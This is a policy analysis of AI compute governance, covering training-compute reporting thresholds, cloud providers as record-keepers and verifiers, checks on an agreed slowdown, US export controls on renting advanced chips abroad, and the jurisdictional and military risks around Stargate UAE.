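Whether this makes the threshold too low depends on what the law requires of developers who cross it. Dozens of companies could reasonably be required to file a short report, but a licence requirement or a halt to training would be hard to justify for a run that has become routine. California and New York partly address this by reserving their heavier duties for developers with revenue above a set level. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a well-funded start-up with no sales could train a model as large as OpenAI's and escape those duties.

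In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to using computing thresholds at all. The main difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2023 order told Commerce to keep its thresholds up to date, but a single number can't track both a dangerous level of capability, which requires lowering it over time, and the few largest developers, which requires raising it. It's better to use compute as a simple first filter and then test the model to determine which duties follow.

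### Cloud providers as intermediaries

A regulator that relies on developers' own reports needs a way to check them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers do this, much as banks help governments detect money laundering. Providers would have four roles: protecting customers' models from theft (securer), keeping records of who used how much compute (record-keeper), checking customers' statements against those records (verifier), and restricting or cutting off customers who broke the rules (enforcer).

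Cloud providers already hold most of the necessary records. They normally know a customer's name, payment details and internet addresses. They also know which chips the customer ordered and for how many hours, because they bill for them, and a customer can hardly falsify this. They monitor power use and the traffic between machines to keep the equipment running, and some measure how heavily each chip is used. They don't normally see the customer's code or data, so they can't tell what a model is for, what the developer trained it on or how it behaves.

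Cloud providers can rule out some large computing runs from billing records alone. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 16-bit precision, or about twice that at 8-bit precision. The provider can therefore confirm, without looking at anything confidential, that the customer has not carried out a run of 10^26 FLOP on those machines. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate "compute accounting".

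For a larger customer, the provider would also have to work out what kind of job was running. Unlike running a finished model for users, training on a large cluster tends to keep the chips busy at a constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. They doubt this result would hold in a commercial datacentre, where hardware and software vary more. An error rate of 5% might also be too high if each false alarm meant reporting an innocent customer.

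Customers could also try to hide a run by altering its pattern of computation, which would probably slow it down, or by dividing it among several providers so that each saw only a part below the threshold. Bank customers do the same when they split a large deposit into small ones. Providers would have to share some information to detect this splitting, and they could look for customers whose rate of use was high enough for a reportable run even if the total was not.

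A cloud provider can already close a customer's account easily, but to shut down one particular model it would need to know which of the customer's jobs was running it. Protection against theft is adequate to stop opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not a hostile state. A technique called confidential computing might one day let a customer prove a fact about a job, such as which safety test it ran, without revealing the code or data. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated it for this purpose in commercial use.

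### When the developer owns its chips

By Epoch AI's median estimates, the three developers that rely mainly on their own or their parent companies' chips (Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI) accounted for about 3.2 million of the five leading developers' 6.1 million H100e in December 2025. Regulators therefore have no independent cloud provider to consult about roughly half of that compute.

The owner of a private cluster has the same logs as a cloud provider, but the regulator can't check them against a second company's records. If Anthropic understated a training run at Project Rainier, its report would not match Amazon's records, and hiding the mismatch would require Amazon's help. Google would keep both sets of records itself. Heim and colleagues would apply cloud providers' duties to internal suppliers of compute as well, so that a company couldn't escape them by having no "customer".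 They also recommend extra outside scrutiny in these cases.

Renting does not guarantee independence either, because a cloud provider that holds shares in a developer, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, profits when the developer advances. SpaceX has less reason to hide Anthropic's activity because the two compete, but it might gain from a false accusation, so a regulator would want to see SpaceX's logs rather than rely on its claims. If Anthropic leases chips from one company and has another run the datacentre, the chip supplier knows what it supplied and the operator knows how much power the site used. A law would have to specify which of them reports, or require both to do so.

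Inspection could replace some of what is lost. The Defense Production Act already allows the US government to examine a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony for national defence purposes. Inspectors could count the chips and compare the total with the vendor's sales. Heim and colleagues suggest a registry of advanced chips that would make such comparisons routine. Electricity bills provide another check. At the rate given earlier, 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, a cluster of 100,000 draws about 125 megawatts and uses about 87 gigawatt-hours in a 29-day run. The power company would have a record of that, unless the datacentre generated its own electricity. Inspectors couldn't tell from the bill whether the chips were training a model or answering requests, so they would still need the computer logs.

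Regulators still need developers to report directly, whoever owns the chips, because developers have the test results and know what they plan to do next. But a false report may go unnoticed for a long time. Employees are the most likely to expose one, and California's law protects those who report serious dangers. Heim and colleagues also favour a whistleblower scheme.

### Privacy, cost and commercial secrecy

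The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* sets out the civil-liberties case against the customer-identification proposal. The Center supports the aim of preventing malicious use of internet infrastructure, but objects that providers would have to ask every user for proof of nationality to identify the foreign ones, then store foreigners' addresses, payment details and access times for long periods. It also argues that the compulsory reports on AI training would reveal information that the Stored Communications Act forbids providers to disclose without a subpoena or similar legal process.

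These objections are strong against a rule that covers every cloud account, but much weaker against one that covers only customers with access to tens of thousands of advanced chips, nearly all of them companies. Heim and colleagues limit their own proposal in this way. A narrower rule would still need to deal with the Stored Communications Act, probably through new legislation.

The burden of reporting also depends on which companies a rule covers. BIS estimated that its reporting rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies affected. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time, which is trivial beside a training run that costs $200 million. The customer-identification proposal would have covered far more businesses. i2Coalition, an association of cloud, datacentre and web-hosting companies, notes in its *Comments of Internet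 Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members are small or medium-sized. Exempting small web hosts with no AI chips would lose regulators very little, because these companies have no information about frontier training.

Commercial secrecy is harder to protect. A list of every large cluster, with its location and its users' plans for the next six months, would be valuable to competitors and foreign spies. BIS promised to keep the information confidential, but also called it "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it. Heim and colleagues would leave most records with the providers, who would hand them over only when the law required it or when they had good reason to suspect a violation. This avoids keeping all the secrets in one place, but it lets providers judge what is suspicious, and some of them build models that compete with their customers'. Requiring an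 automatic report above a fixed level of use would leave providers less discretion.

Customers could also move to countries with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues take this risk seriously enough to want an international body that aligns national requirements, like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The risk is probably smaller for frontier training than for ordinary cloud services, because few countries have a cluster of 100,000 chips available.

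### Compute records and an agreed slowdown

Proposals made in 2026 to pace AI development raise the question of how the parties to a slowdown could check on one another. An agreement binding the five leading American developers and the five hyperscalers would involve only eight companies, because Google and Meta belong to both groups. The other six are Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX.

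An agreement covering eight companies would include the developers most likely to train the next frontier model, but not everyone with enough chips to train a large one. Owners other than the hyperscalers held 29% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 5.8 million H100e. Excluding SpaceX's share leaves around 5.2 million, enough for 52 clusters of 100,000 chips, each able to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. The true number of such clusters is much lower because many of these chips are in small clusters or not yet installed. Some of the chips belong to Chinese companies, however, and an agreement that left out China's leading developers would give American developers a strong reason to stay out or leave.

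All eight companies are American, and *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* suggests that a state can use its legal authority over its own companies to regulate datacentres abroad. In its sample of projects outside the United States, American companies operated 56% by investment value of those with reported AI uses. The researchers could not identify an operator for another 25%. The US government could therefore require records from a large part of the world's AI datacentres, but it would need help from other governments, especially China's, to cover the rest.

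Suppose the parties agreed not to carry out any run above 10^27 FLOP for six months. At 40% of peak speed, OpenAI's fleet of December 2025 could perform about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in that time, so a forbidden run would need about 9% of it. Inspectors who could account for 95% of the fleet's work could be fairly sure that OpenAI had complied, because the other 5% would be too small for a forbidden run. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, a forbidden run would need less than 1% of the fleet, and inspectors would have to account for more than 99%. A low limit is therefore much harder to verify for a developer with a large fleet.

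To account for the work a cluster does, inspectors have to tell training from inference, and newer methods have made this harder. In reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the training looks like ordinary use. Inspectors might have to ask developers to declare each large job in advance and then compare the logs with the declarations. These checks would not reveal an undeclared cluster, so an agreement would also need chip sales records and a search for unexplained power use.

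Compute records also can't confirm that AI progress has slowed. A developer could respect the limit on training and still improve its models through better data or algorithms, or by letting them use more compute per answer. To limit capabilities, the parties would need outside evaluators with access to the models, including unreleased ones. Records are best suited to confirming a complete pause at a site used only for training, because the chips there would draw far less power than usual for weeks. The electricity supplier could confirm the drop without seeing the developer's secrets.

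## Export controls: when the chips stay abroad but the user does not

The United States can regulate some foreign datacentres that no American company owns or operates, because its export rules apply to the chips inside them. The rules restrict exports, which take an item out of the United States; reexports, which move it between two foreign countries; and in-country transfers, which change its user or its use within one foreign country. They also cover chips made abroad with American technology. An Nvidia accelerator made in Taiwan and installed near Kuala Lumpur can therefore need a US licence even if it has never been in the United States.

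A tenant who rents that accelerator sends data and instructions over a network and gets results back, but receives no hardware. In 2009 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, concluded that providing computing capacity this way fell outside the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". After the United States began restricting AI chips in 2022, a Chinese company could therefore apparently rent a chip abroad even if selling that chip to the company required a licence.

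### The rules since 2022

| Measure | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls of October 2022, widened in October 2023 | Advanced AI chips for China, or for Chinese companies in other countries | In force |
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Advanced chips for any country, and the internal values (weights) of some AI models | Never enforced; rescinded on 19 November 2026 |
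| Licensing policy for China, January 2026 | Applications to sell China certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200 | Final rule, but few sales |
| Remote Access Security Act | Remote use of controlled items | Through the House but not the Senate |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chips for foreign datacentres that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries | In force since 19 November 2026 |

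The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) recounts in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that the 2022 controls covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them. A year later, BIS extended them to chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary then faced the same restrictions as its parent, but the rule did not expressly mention renting compute.

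The October 2023 census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues already showed the effect of export controls on China's own clouds. China had 27 cloud regions with GPUs, more than the 22 in the United States, but none of them offered the H100, which was available in eight of the American regions. Most of the Chinese regions relied on the V100, a 2017 chip too slow for the controls to cover.

The diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, would have replaced controls aimed at particular countries with a worldwide system, with licence terms that depended on the destination, the amount of compute and the recipient's security. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not remove it from the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule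 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies were unsure in the meantime which parts of the rule still reflected BIS's views.

In January 2026 the administration made direct chip sales to China easier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips. One condition, printed in the Federal Register (2026), limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. Another requires the buyer to screen its own customers for unauthorised remote access. Sales have still been slow, and Nvidia said in August that its revenue from Chinese datacentres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

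The same week, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS license remote access and punish violations, as it does for exports. Several lawmakers now want to attach this and other chip proposals to the annual defence bill. If the Act is not law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

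### How the November rule reaches a rental

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted without waiting for the Senate. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign datacentre if the supplier knows that the site will provide a significant volume of compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

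The licence requirement also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a datacentre in Thailand has served only Thai customers and then takes on a large Chinese one, BIS treats the new use of the chips as an in-country transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing them. BIS can therefore regulate the rental without calling the service itself an export. Datacentres in the United States appear to fall outside the rule because their chips have never left the country. The Remote Access Security Act could cover them, since it would regulate access directly.

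BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and the limit equals

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s.

At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would need about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The limit is therefore far below the size of a frontier training cluster. It is also less than half of what the diffusion rule would have let a company export without a licence as a small order. A low limit makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from small rentals, and BIS adds together sites that share work over a network. But a low limit also means many ordinary business customers will need a licence. BIS exempts systems that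 only recommend products or content, if the supplier reports the arrangement.

Suppliers must find out what checks a foreign datacentre makes on its customers. If the datacentre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers indirect access, for instance when a customer from another country uses the datacentre to train models for a Chinese company.

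Another provision favours American ownership. Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. A Malaysian cloud company must wait for BIS's approval, while Amazon can equip a datacentre in Malaysia without it. Malaysia may end up with just as much compute on its territory, but with less of it Malaysian-owned.

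The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it thought it needed new powers, and WilmerHale doubts that current law clearly supports every part of the rule. BIS's legal case is strongest for new shipments, because it can attach conditions before a chip leaves the supplier. Its authority over a foreign operator that already has the chips and only changes customers is easier to challenge.

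### Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia

The best-documented rental involves INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. It rented servers in Indonesia with about 2,300 Nvidia accelerators, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* on the Polish news site Telepolis. The deal covered 32 racks of GB200s and was reportedly worth about $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the servers only after finding its Chinese customer.

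Each of these accelerators has about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100, so together they amount to roughly 5,750 H100e, nearly eight times the new limit. At 40% of peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 50 days, but one of 10^26 FLOP would take more than 16 months. The cluster could therefore train a substantial model, but it is too small to keep up with the leading developers.

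Telepolis also relays claims that much larger companies did the same, with Alibaba and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, training their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in rented Southeast Asian datacentres.

At the time, lawyers widely thought such rentals were legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes datacentres that companies built across the region, in apparent compliance with the law, to serve Chinese customers. BIS now disputes part of that view, maintaining in the introduction to the November rule that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered both chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company and datacentres where a Chinese company used more than half of the compute. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

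On BIS's reading, the legality of the INF Tech deal could depend on whether one counts only the servers it rented or everything in the datacentre. The Chinese company's influence on the purchase might also matter. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and those claims are hard to reconcile with BIS's published advice that computing services were not exports. The case that a rental was lawful before November is much stronger if the Chinese tenant used less than half of the site.

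Epoch AI's ownership figures leave these rentals out, so they are a reasonable guide to what Chinese companies own but a lower bound on what they can use. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e, and their share had been falling. That figure includes all of Huawei's AI chips, which Epoch AI attributes to Chinese customers. INF Tech's cluster would add only about 0.6% to the Chinese total.

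### Does rented access defeat the controls?

Michael Lawler, the Republican congressman who sponsored the bill, told Congress that the existing rules let China "access our tech through the cloud", according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If the controls are meant to limit the AI systems that Chinese organisations can build, the location of the chips makes little difference, because a model trained in Indonesia is as useful for cyber-espionage or weapons design as the same model trained in Shanghai. INF Tech's case supports Lawler's argument. By renting GB200s, the company got better hardware than it could legally have bought, since Washington still does not allow Nvidia to sell that generation of chips to China.

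The argument for allowing rentals is that they leave someone outside China in control of the hardware. A chip sold to a company in Shanghai may run for years, and the United States has no practical way to take it back. A rented chip stays with an operator who knows the customer, measures the customer's use and can close the account. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe how the country hosting a datacentre could require checks on algorithms and data when they arrive, and restrict systems that fail. The customer also depends on the operator's permission to keep using the chip.

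The two sides are comparing rental with different alternatives. Renting leaves the United States with more control if a Chinese company would otherwise buy the same chip, but if the company would otherwise have to do without, as with the GB200, renting just gives it more compute. Under current policy, the United States may approve the sale of thousands of H200s to a datacentre in China, where no foreign operator can switch them off, yet it requires a licence before a Malaysian datacentre can rent a Chinese company the equivalent of 1,000 H100s.

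### What an operator can actually cut off

An operator can interrupt a service that answers customers' requests at any time, but it can stop a training run only before the run finishes. After that, the model is a set of files that the tenant can copy to China. Cutting off a cluster like INF Tech's on day 30 of a 50-day run would interrupt the training. By day 60, the tenant would already have the model and would lose only the chance to train the next one there.

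An operator's billing records don't normally show what a tenant's model is for, and the US government did not automatically receive even the information a foreign operator had. The unfinished customer-identification rule would have covered foreign companies mainly as resellers. The November rule helps by requiring suppliers to ask about a datacentre's customers. Host states may also require disclosures. Malaysia's trade minister has said that datacentres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

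The operator must also be willing to cut the tenant off. An American operator would have to obey an order from Washington, but an Indonesian operator that bought its servers for one Chinese customer would lose the income it was counting on to pay for them. BIS can threaten to withhold future chips, which should work better on a company that wants to expand than on one that already has all the machines it needs. Existing providers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Nvidia can make the same threat as a supplier, and has told customers that it will not sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

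Rented access is easier to revoke than a sale, but only if the operator is within reach of American law or pressure, and revoking it cannot undo computing the tenant has already done. This supports licensed rentals more than unregulated ones. The rule provides for case-by-case decisions, so BIS could, for example, approve a rental on condition that the operator keeps logs, limits the size of the cluster and renews the contract every few months. If BIS refuses nearly every application, it will give up the leverage of having Chinese companies as tenants.

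### China's own chips and datacentres

China's government has pressed companies to use domestic AI chips from suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon. Telepolis reports that even the best of these are slower than Western chips and use more power, so Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia. Huawei is ahead of Nvidia as a source of AI compute in China based on the chips' rated speed, but Epoch AI cautions that this may not reflect how they perform in practice.

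The state also builds and coordinates computing capacity. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme, launched in 2022, steers datacentres to inland provinces with cheaper land and electricity and connects them to eastern cities. China had 32% of the supercomputers on the TOP500 list, more than any other country, according to OECD figures cited by Lehdonvirta and colleagues. Governments typically fund such machines for scientific and military work, and most were not designed for AI training, so counting them overstates the computing capacity China can offer an AI developer.

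The evidence on how fully China uses its AI datacentres is poor. Chinese press reports in 2025 described many of the newer ones as largely idle, but these reports are not a national measurement. Epoch AI's estimate counts the chips that vendors have sold, whether or not they are installed or in use, so it doesn't show how heavily they are used. For example, if Chinese companies used their 1 million H100e at 30% utilisation, the chips would do as much work as 300,000 in constant use.

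Renting abroad would still be useful to Chinese companies even if datacentres in China sat idle. A national network can send small jobs and customers' requests to whichever site has room, but slow links and mismatched chips would hamper a single large training run spread across sites. INF Tech's decision to rent in Indonesia suggests that domestic compute was not yet a good substitute for at least some developers. Threatening to end such a lease will be less effective as Huawei's chips improve, and refusing licences now would give Chinese companies another reason to buy Huawei's chips.

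## Stargate UAE: one datacentre under several governments

Stargate UAE is a cluster of AI datacentres under construction in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). An Emirati company is building it, two American companies are to operate it, and its Nvidia chips need US permission to enter the country. The division of powers resembles the one in the Porto example, but the site is far larger and two governments treat it as strategic.

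### Who owns, runs and uses the site

The Emirati firm G42 is building the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to the official notice *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi* adds that G42 is funding the project. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. G42's subsidiary Khazna is the developer, so the buildings probably belong to the G42 group.

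It isn't publicly clear who owns the land or the chips. The US government has approved G42 as a buyer of chips, but it also lets OpenAI and Oracle bring their own into the UAE. It's also unclear how OpenAI and Oracle will divide the work of operating the datacentre. OpenAI will presumably be a large user as well. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

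Stargate UAE accounts for 1 gigawatt of the 5 gigawatts planned for the whole UAE–US AI Campus. Press reports often give the campus total as the project's size.

| Part of the campus | Capacity | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | Two buildings enclosed; handover to customers due this year |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | 800 MW | Expected to go ahead on the original site |
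| Rest of the campus | 4,000 MW | Planned, probably at several sites across the UAE |

A Khazna executive gave the handover date in August, in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). The first phase is only 4% of the planned campus, but it could power about 160,000 H100s, assuming 25 megawatts for every 20,000. The full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

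The cluster and the campus are also confused in cost estimates. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports the minister's figure as the cost of the whole 5-gigawatt project. Reuters gives $30 billion for the 1-gigawatt cluster alone, which is more plausible because $30 billion spread over 5 gigawatts would leave about $7,500 for each H100 the campus could power, far too little to buy the chip, let alone house it.

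### What Washington allows

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 accelerators. Even if each used twice as much power as an H100, they would draw under 90 megawatts, less than half the capacity of the first phase. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "vague mandate" and urged the department to publish the requirements. Until it does, outsiders can't check whether G42 complies with them or tell whether it has to report who its customers are.

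A BIS rule widened access in July 2026. As the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out, advanced chips still need a licence to enter the UAE unless they are going to one of three groups:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries, among them OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon

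In *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, the lawyers Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) warn exporters that the company receiving the chips and every end user must be on the approved list. It's less certain that this requirement covers an Emirati bank that only rents computing time. It probably doesn't under BIS's older view that renting out compute isn't an export.

The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. The rule does not define the phrase. June Park, a political economist interviewed in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), says it could mean moving their headquarters, accepting an American parent or changing their shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring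 the companies.

### Territory and nationality

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may claim authority over a datacentre. Under the territorial principle, a state can regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there, so the UAE has authority over Stargate UAE because the site is in Abu Dhabi. Under the nationality principle, a state can regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad, so the United States has authority over OpenAI and Oracle because they are American.

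These claims can overlap. If someone used the cluster to attack a hospital in Ohio, the United States would have a territorial claim too, because the harm occurred there. A customer's home state might also claim authority over its citizens' data. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* stresses that a valid legal claim doesn't guarantee control, which also depends on the company's cooperation, any agreements between the states and a government's power to enforce its orders.

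Suppose that in 2028 a Dubai company is renting 10,000 chips at Stargate UAE to train a model, and the UAE decides to stop the training. If Emirati law permits this, a regulator can send an order to the operators' local offices, where staff would find the customer's account and end the job. If the operators refuse, the UAE can fine them, detain their managers or send in the police. It can also cut the power, though that would stop every other customer's work in the building. If the customer has already saved a copy of the half-trained model in another country, the UAE can't easily stop it from resuming the training there.

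Now suppose the order comes from Washington, under an American law that permits it. The US government serves it on OpenAI and Oracle at their headquarters. An engineer in the United States can probably suspend the account without anyone entering the datacentre, so Emirati officials may first hear of it from the customer. The companies would probably comply, because their executives and most of their assets are within reach of American courts.

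If the UAE objected and ordered the training to continue, local staff would struggle to obey without the operators' software and passwords. The government could seize the site and ask G42 to run it. G42 might manage this after some weeks or months, but it could expect no more spare parts or new chips from the United States. Keeping the job running for long would therefore require both governments' cooperation. Either could stop it fairly easily, so the customer is more likely to lose service than if only one government had authority over the site.

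The outcome would be different if G42 operated the machines itself, because the US government would have no American operator to instruct. It could threaten to withhold future chips, but that wouldn't stop training already under way. If G42 became an American company to keep its exemption, the US government would gain authority over it by nationality. The condition in the July rule could therefore extend US authority to the only major party to the project that the government can't now command.

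### How common American operators are

Stargate UAE is an unusually large example of a common arrangement. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, by Aris Richardson of the research institute RAND and seven co-authors, covers 775 existing and planned datacentre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. The researchers first asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects". When the answer was unclear, they searched Google and industry databases. They checked every entry by hand and recorded who would run each site or provide cloud services on it. They did not count companies that supplied only money or hardware as operators.

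Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the study used investment value as a proxy for computing capacity. Investment across the projects totals $360 billion.

| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside the US and China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
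| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one project in five, but these tend to be the most expensive. The main weakness of the figures is that some projects have no identified operator. American companies' share of the total value would stay at 48% if they ran none of those projects and rise to 84% if they ran all of them. For AI projects, the range is 56% to 81%.

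Investment value is also a rough proxy. It doesn't account for bulk discounts or differences in building costs, and a dollar spent on a datacentre for ordinary data storage counts as much as a dollar spent on AI chips. The initial question may also have skewed the sample, because it was about partnerships with large companies. Projects in China are probably under-represented.

The Oxford census of cloud regions found 106 regions with accelerators outside the United States, and American companies ran at least 61 of them, or 58%. That is close to the 56% for AI projects, although the census counted regions instead of money.

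Richardson and her co-authors also estimate the US government's potential legal reach over the whole world's compute. They start from a figure of 54% for the share of capacity on American soil and add the American-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The result, 76%, is a rough guide. The 54% comes from Synergy Research Group's count of hyperscale datacentres, which leaves out smaller sites. The researchers also warn that missing Chinese projects may make the total too high.

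The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the partners announced Stargate UAE. At $30 billion, that cluster alone would raise the American share of value outside the United States from 48% to about 52%. A few projects of this size could make the published figures outdated.

### What each side gets

The UAE gains computing capacity within its borders, which it can tax, inspect and connect to its own institutions. It also gains bargaining power, because American companies that depend on the site will have a reason to defend the UAE's relationship with the United States in Washington. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that there was "a genuine lock-in effect between American hyperscalers and the Gulf". Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, MGX, has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

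The United States keeps American companies in charge of the machines and can withhold the next generation of chips. In return for access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American datacentres. OpenAI, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*, says the UAE will invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar it spends on the Abu Dhabi cluster.

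The Middle East Institute argues that partnerships like this help the United States stay ahead of China by adding to the total compute that it and its allies can use. Sending chips to Abu Dhabi adds to that total sooner if American datacentres have chips they can't yet power, but if chips are scarce, it only moves compute from one country to another.

One Emirati objection is that the arrangement leaves the UAE dependent on American permission. If G42's exemption lapsed, chips already delivered would keep working provided their operators cooperated, but the cluster would fall behind within a few years without replacements. The UAE is still better placed than Saudi Arabia, whose state-backed company Humain received the same approval in November 2025 but holds a licence that the US government can revoke.

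Critics in the United States can object to putting strategic capacity in an authoritarian state. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the company's programme of partnerships with governments as "rooted in democratic values", but the UAE has hereditary rulers and bans political parties. Emirati citizens have little power to challenge how their government uses the cluster, for example for surveillance. A government with physical access to the machines might also steal the models on them. An Abu Dhabi company paid $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, which led Democratic lawmakers to ask whether private money influenced the chip approvals.

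Having American companies run the site reduces some of these risks. OpenAI and Oracle can refuse a customer and keep their most sensitive models elsewhere. The objection is strongest against storing an unreleased frontier model in Abu Dhabi, because its theft would do the most damage. It is weaker against using the site to answer requests with models the public can already use, though surveillance would remain a concern.

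Supporters reply that the UAE would otherwise buy Chinese technology. That threat is not very convincing while Chinese developers themselves still prefer Nvidia's chips.

### Datacentres as military targets

In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacentres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Amazon confirmed that drones had directly struck the two in the UAE, causing structural damage and disrupting their power. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the attack in Bahrain and said that the datacentre had helped to supply intelligence to the US military, though the Guard is the only source for that explanation.

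AWS divides its UAE cloud into zones, which are groups of datacentres that can back one another up. In September it said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of the damaged zones.

Stargate UAE faces the same danger. In a video released in April, Iran's armed forces named it as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

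Emirati officials are reconsidering the design. Reuters' sources expect the first gigawatt of capacity to stay where it is, with added protection, and the rest of the campus to become a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering air defences, underground halls and, for military data, chambers inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned and that it keeps the details under review.

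Spreading compute across more sites would limit what a single attack could destroy, and large training runs could still be possible. A 200-megawatt site with 160,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 18 days at 40% of peak speed. A larger run would have to use several sites at once, linked by slower connections. Inspectors would also have more places to visit.

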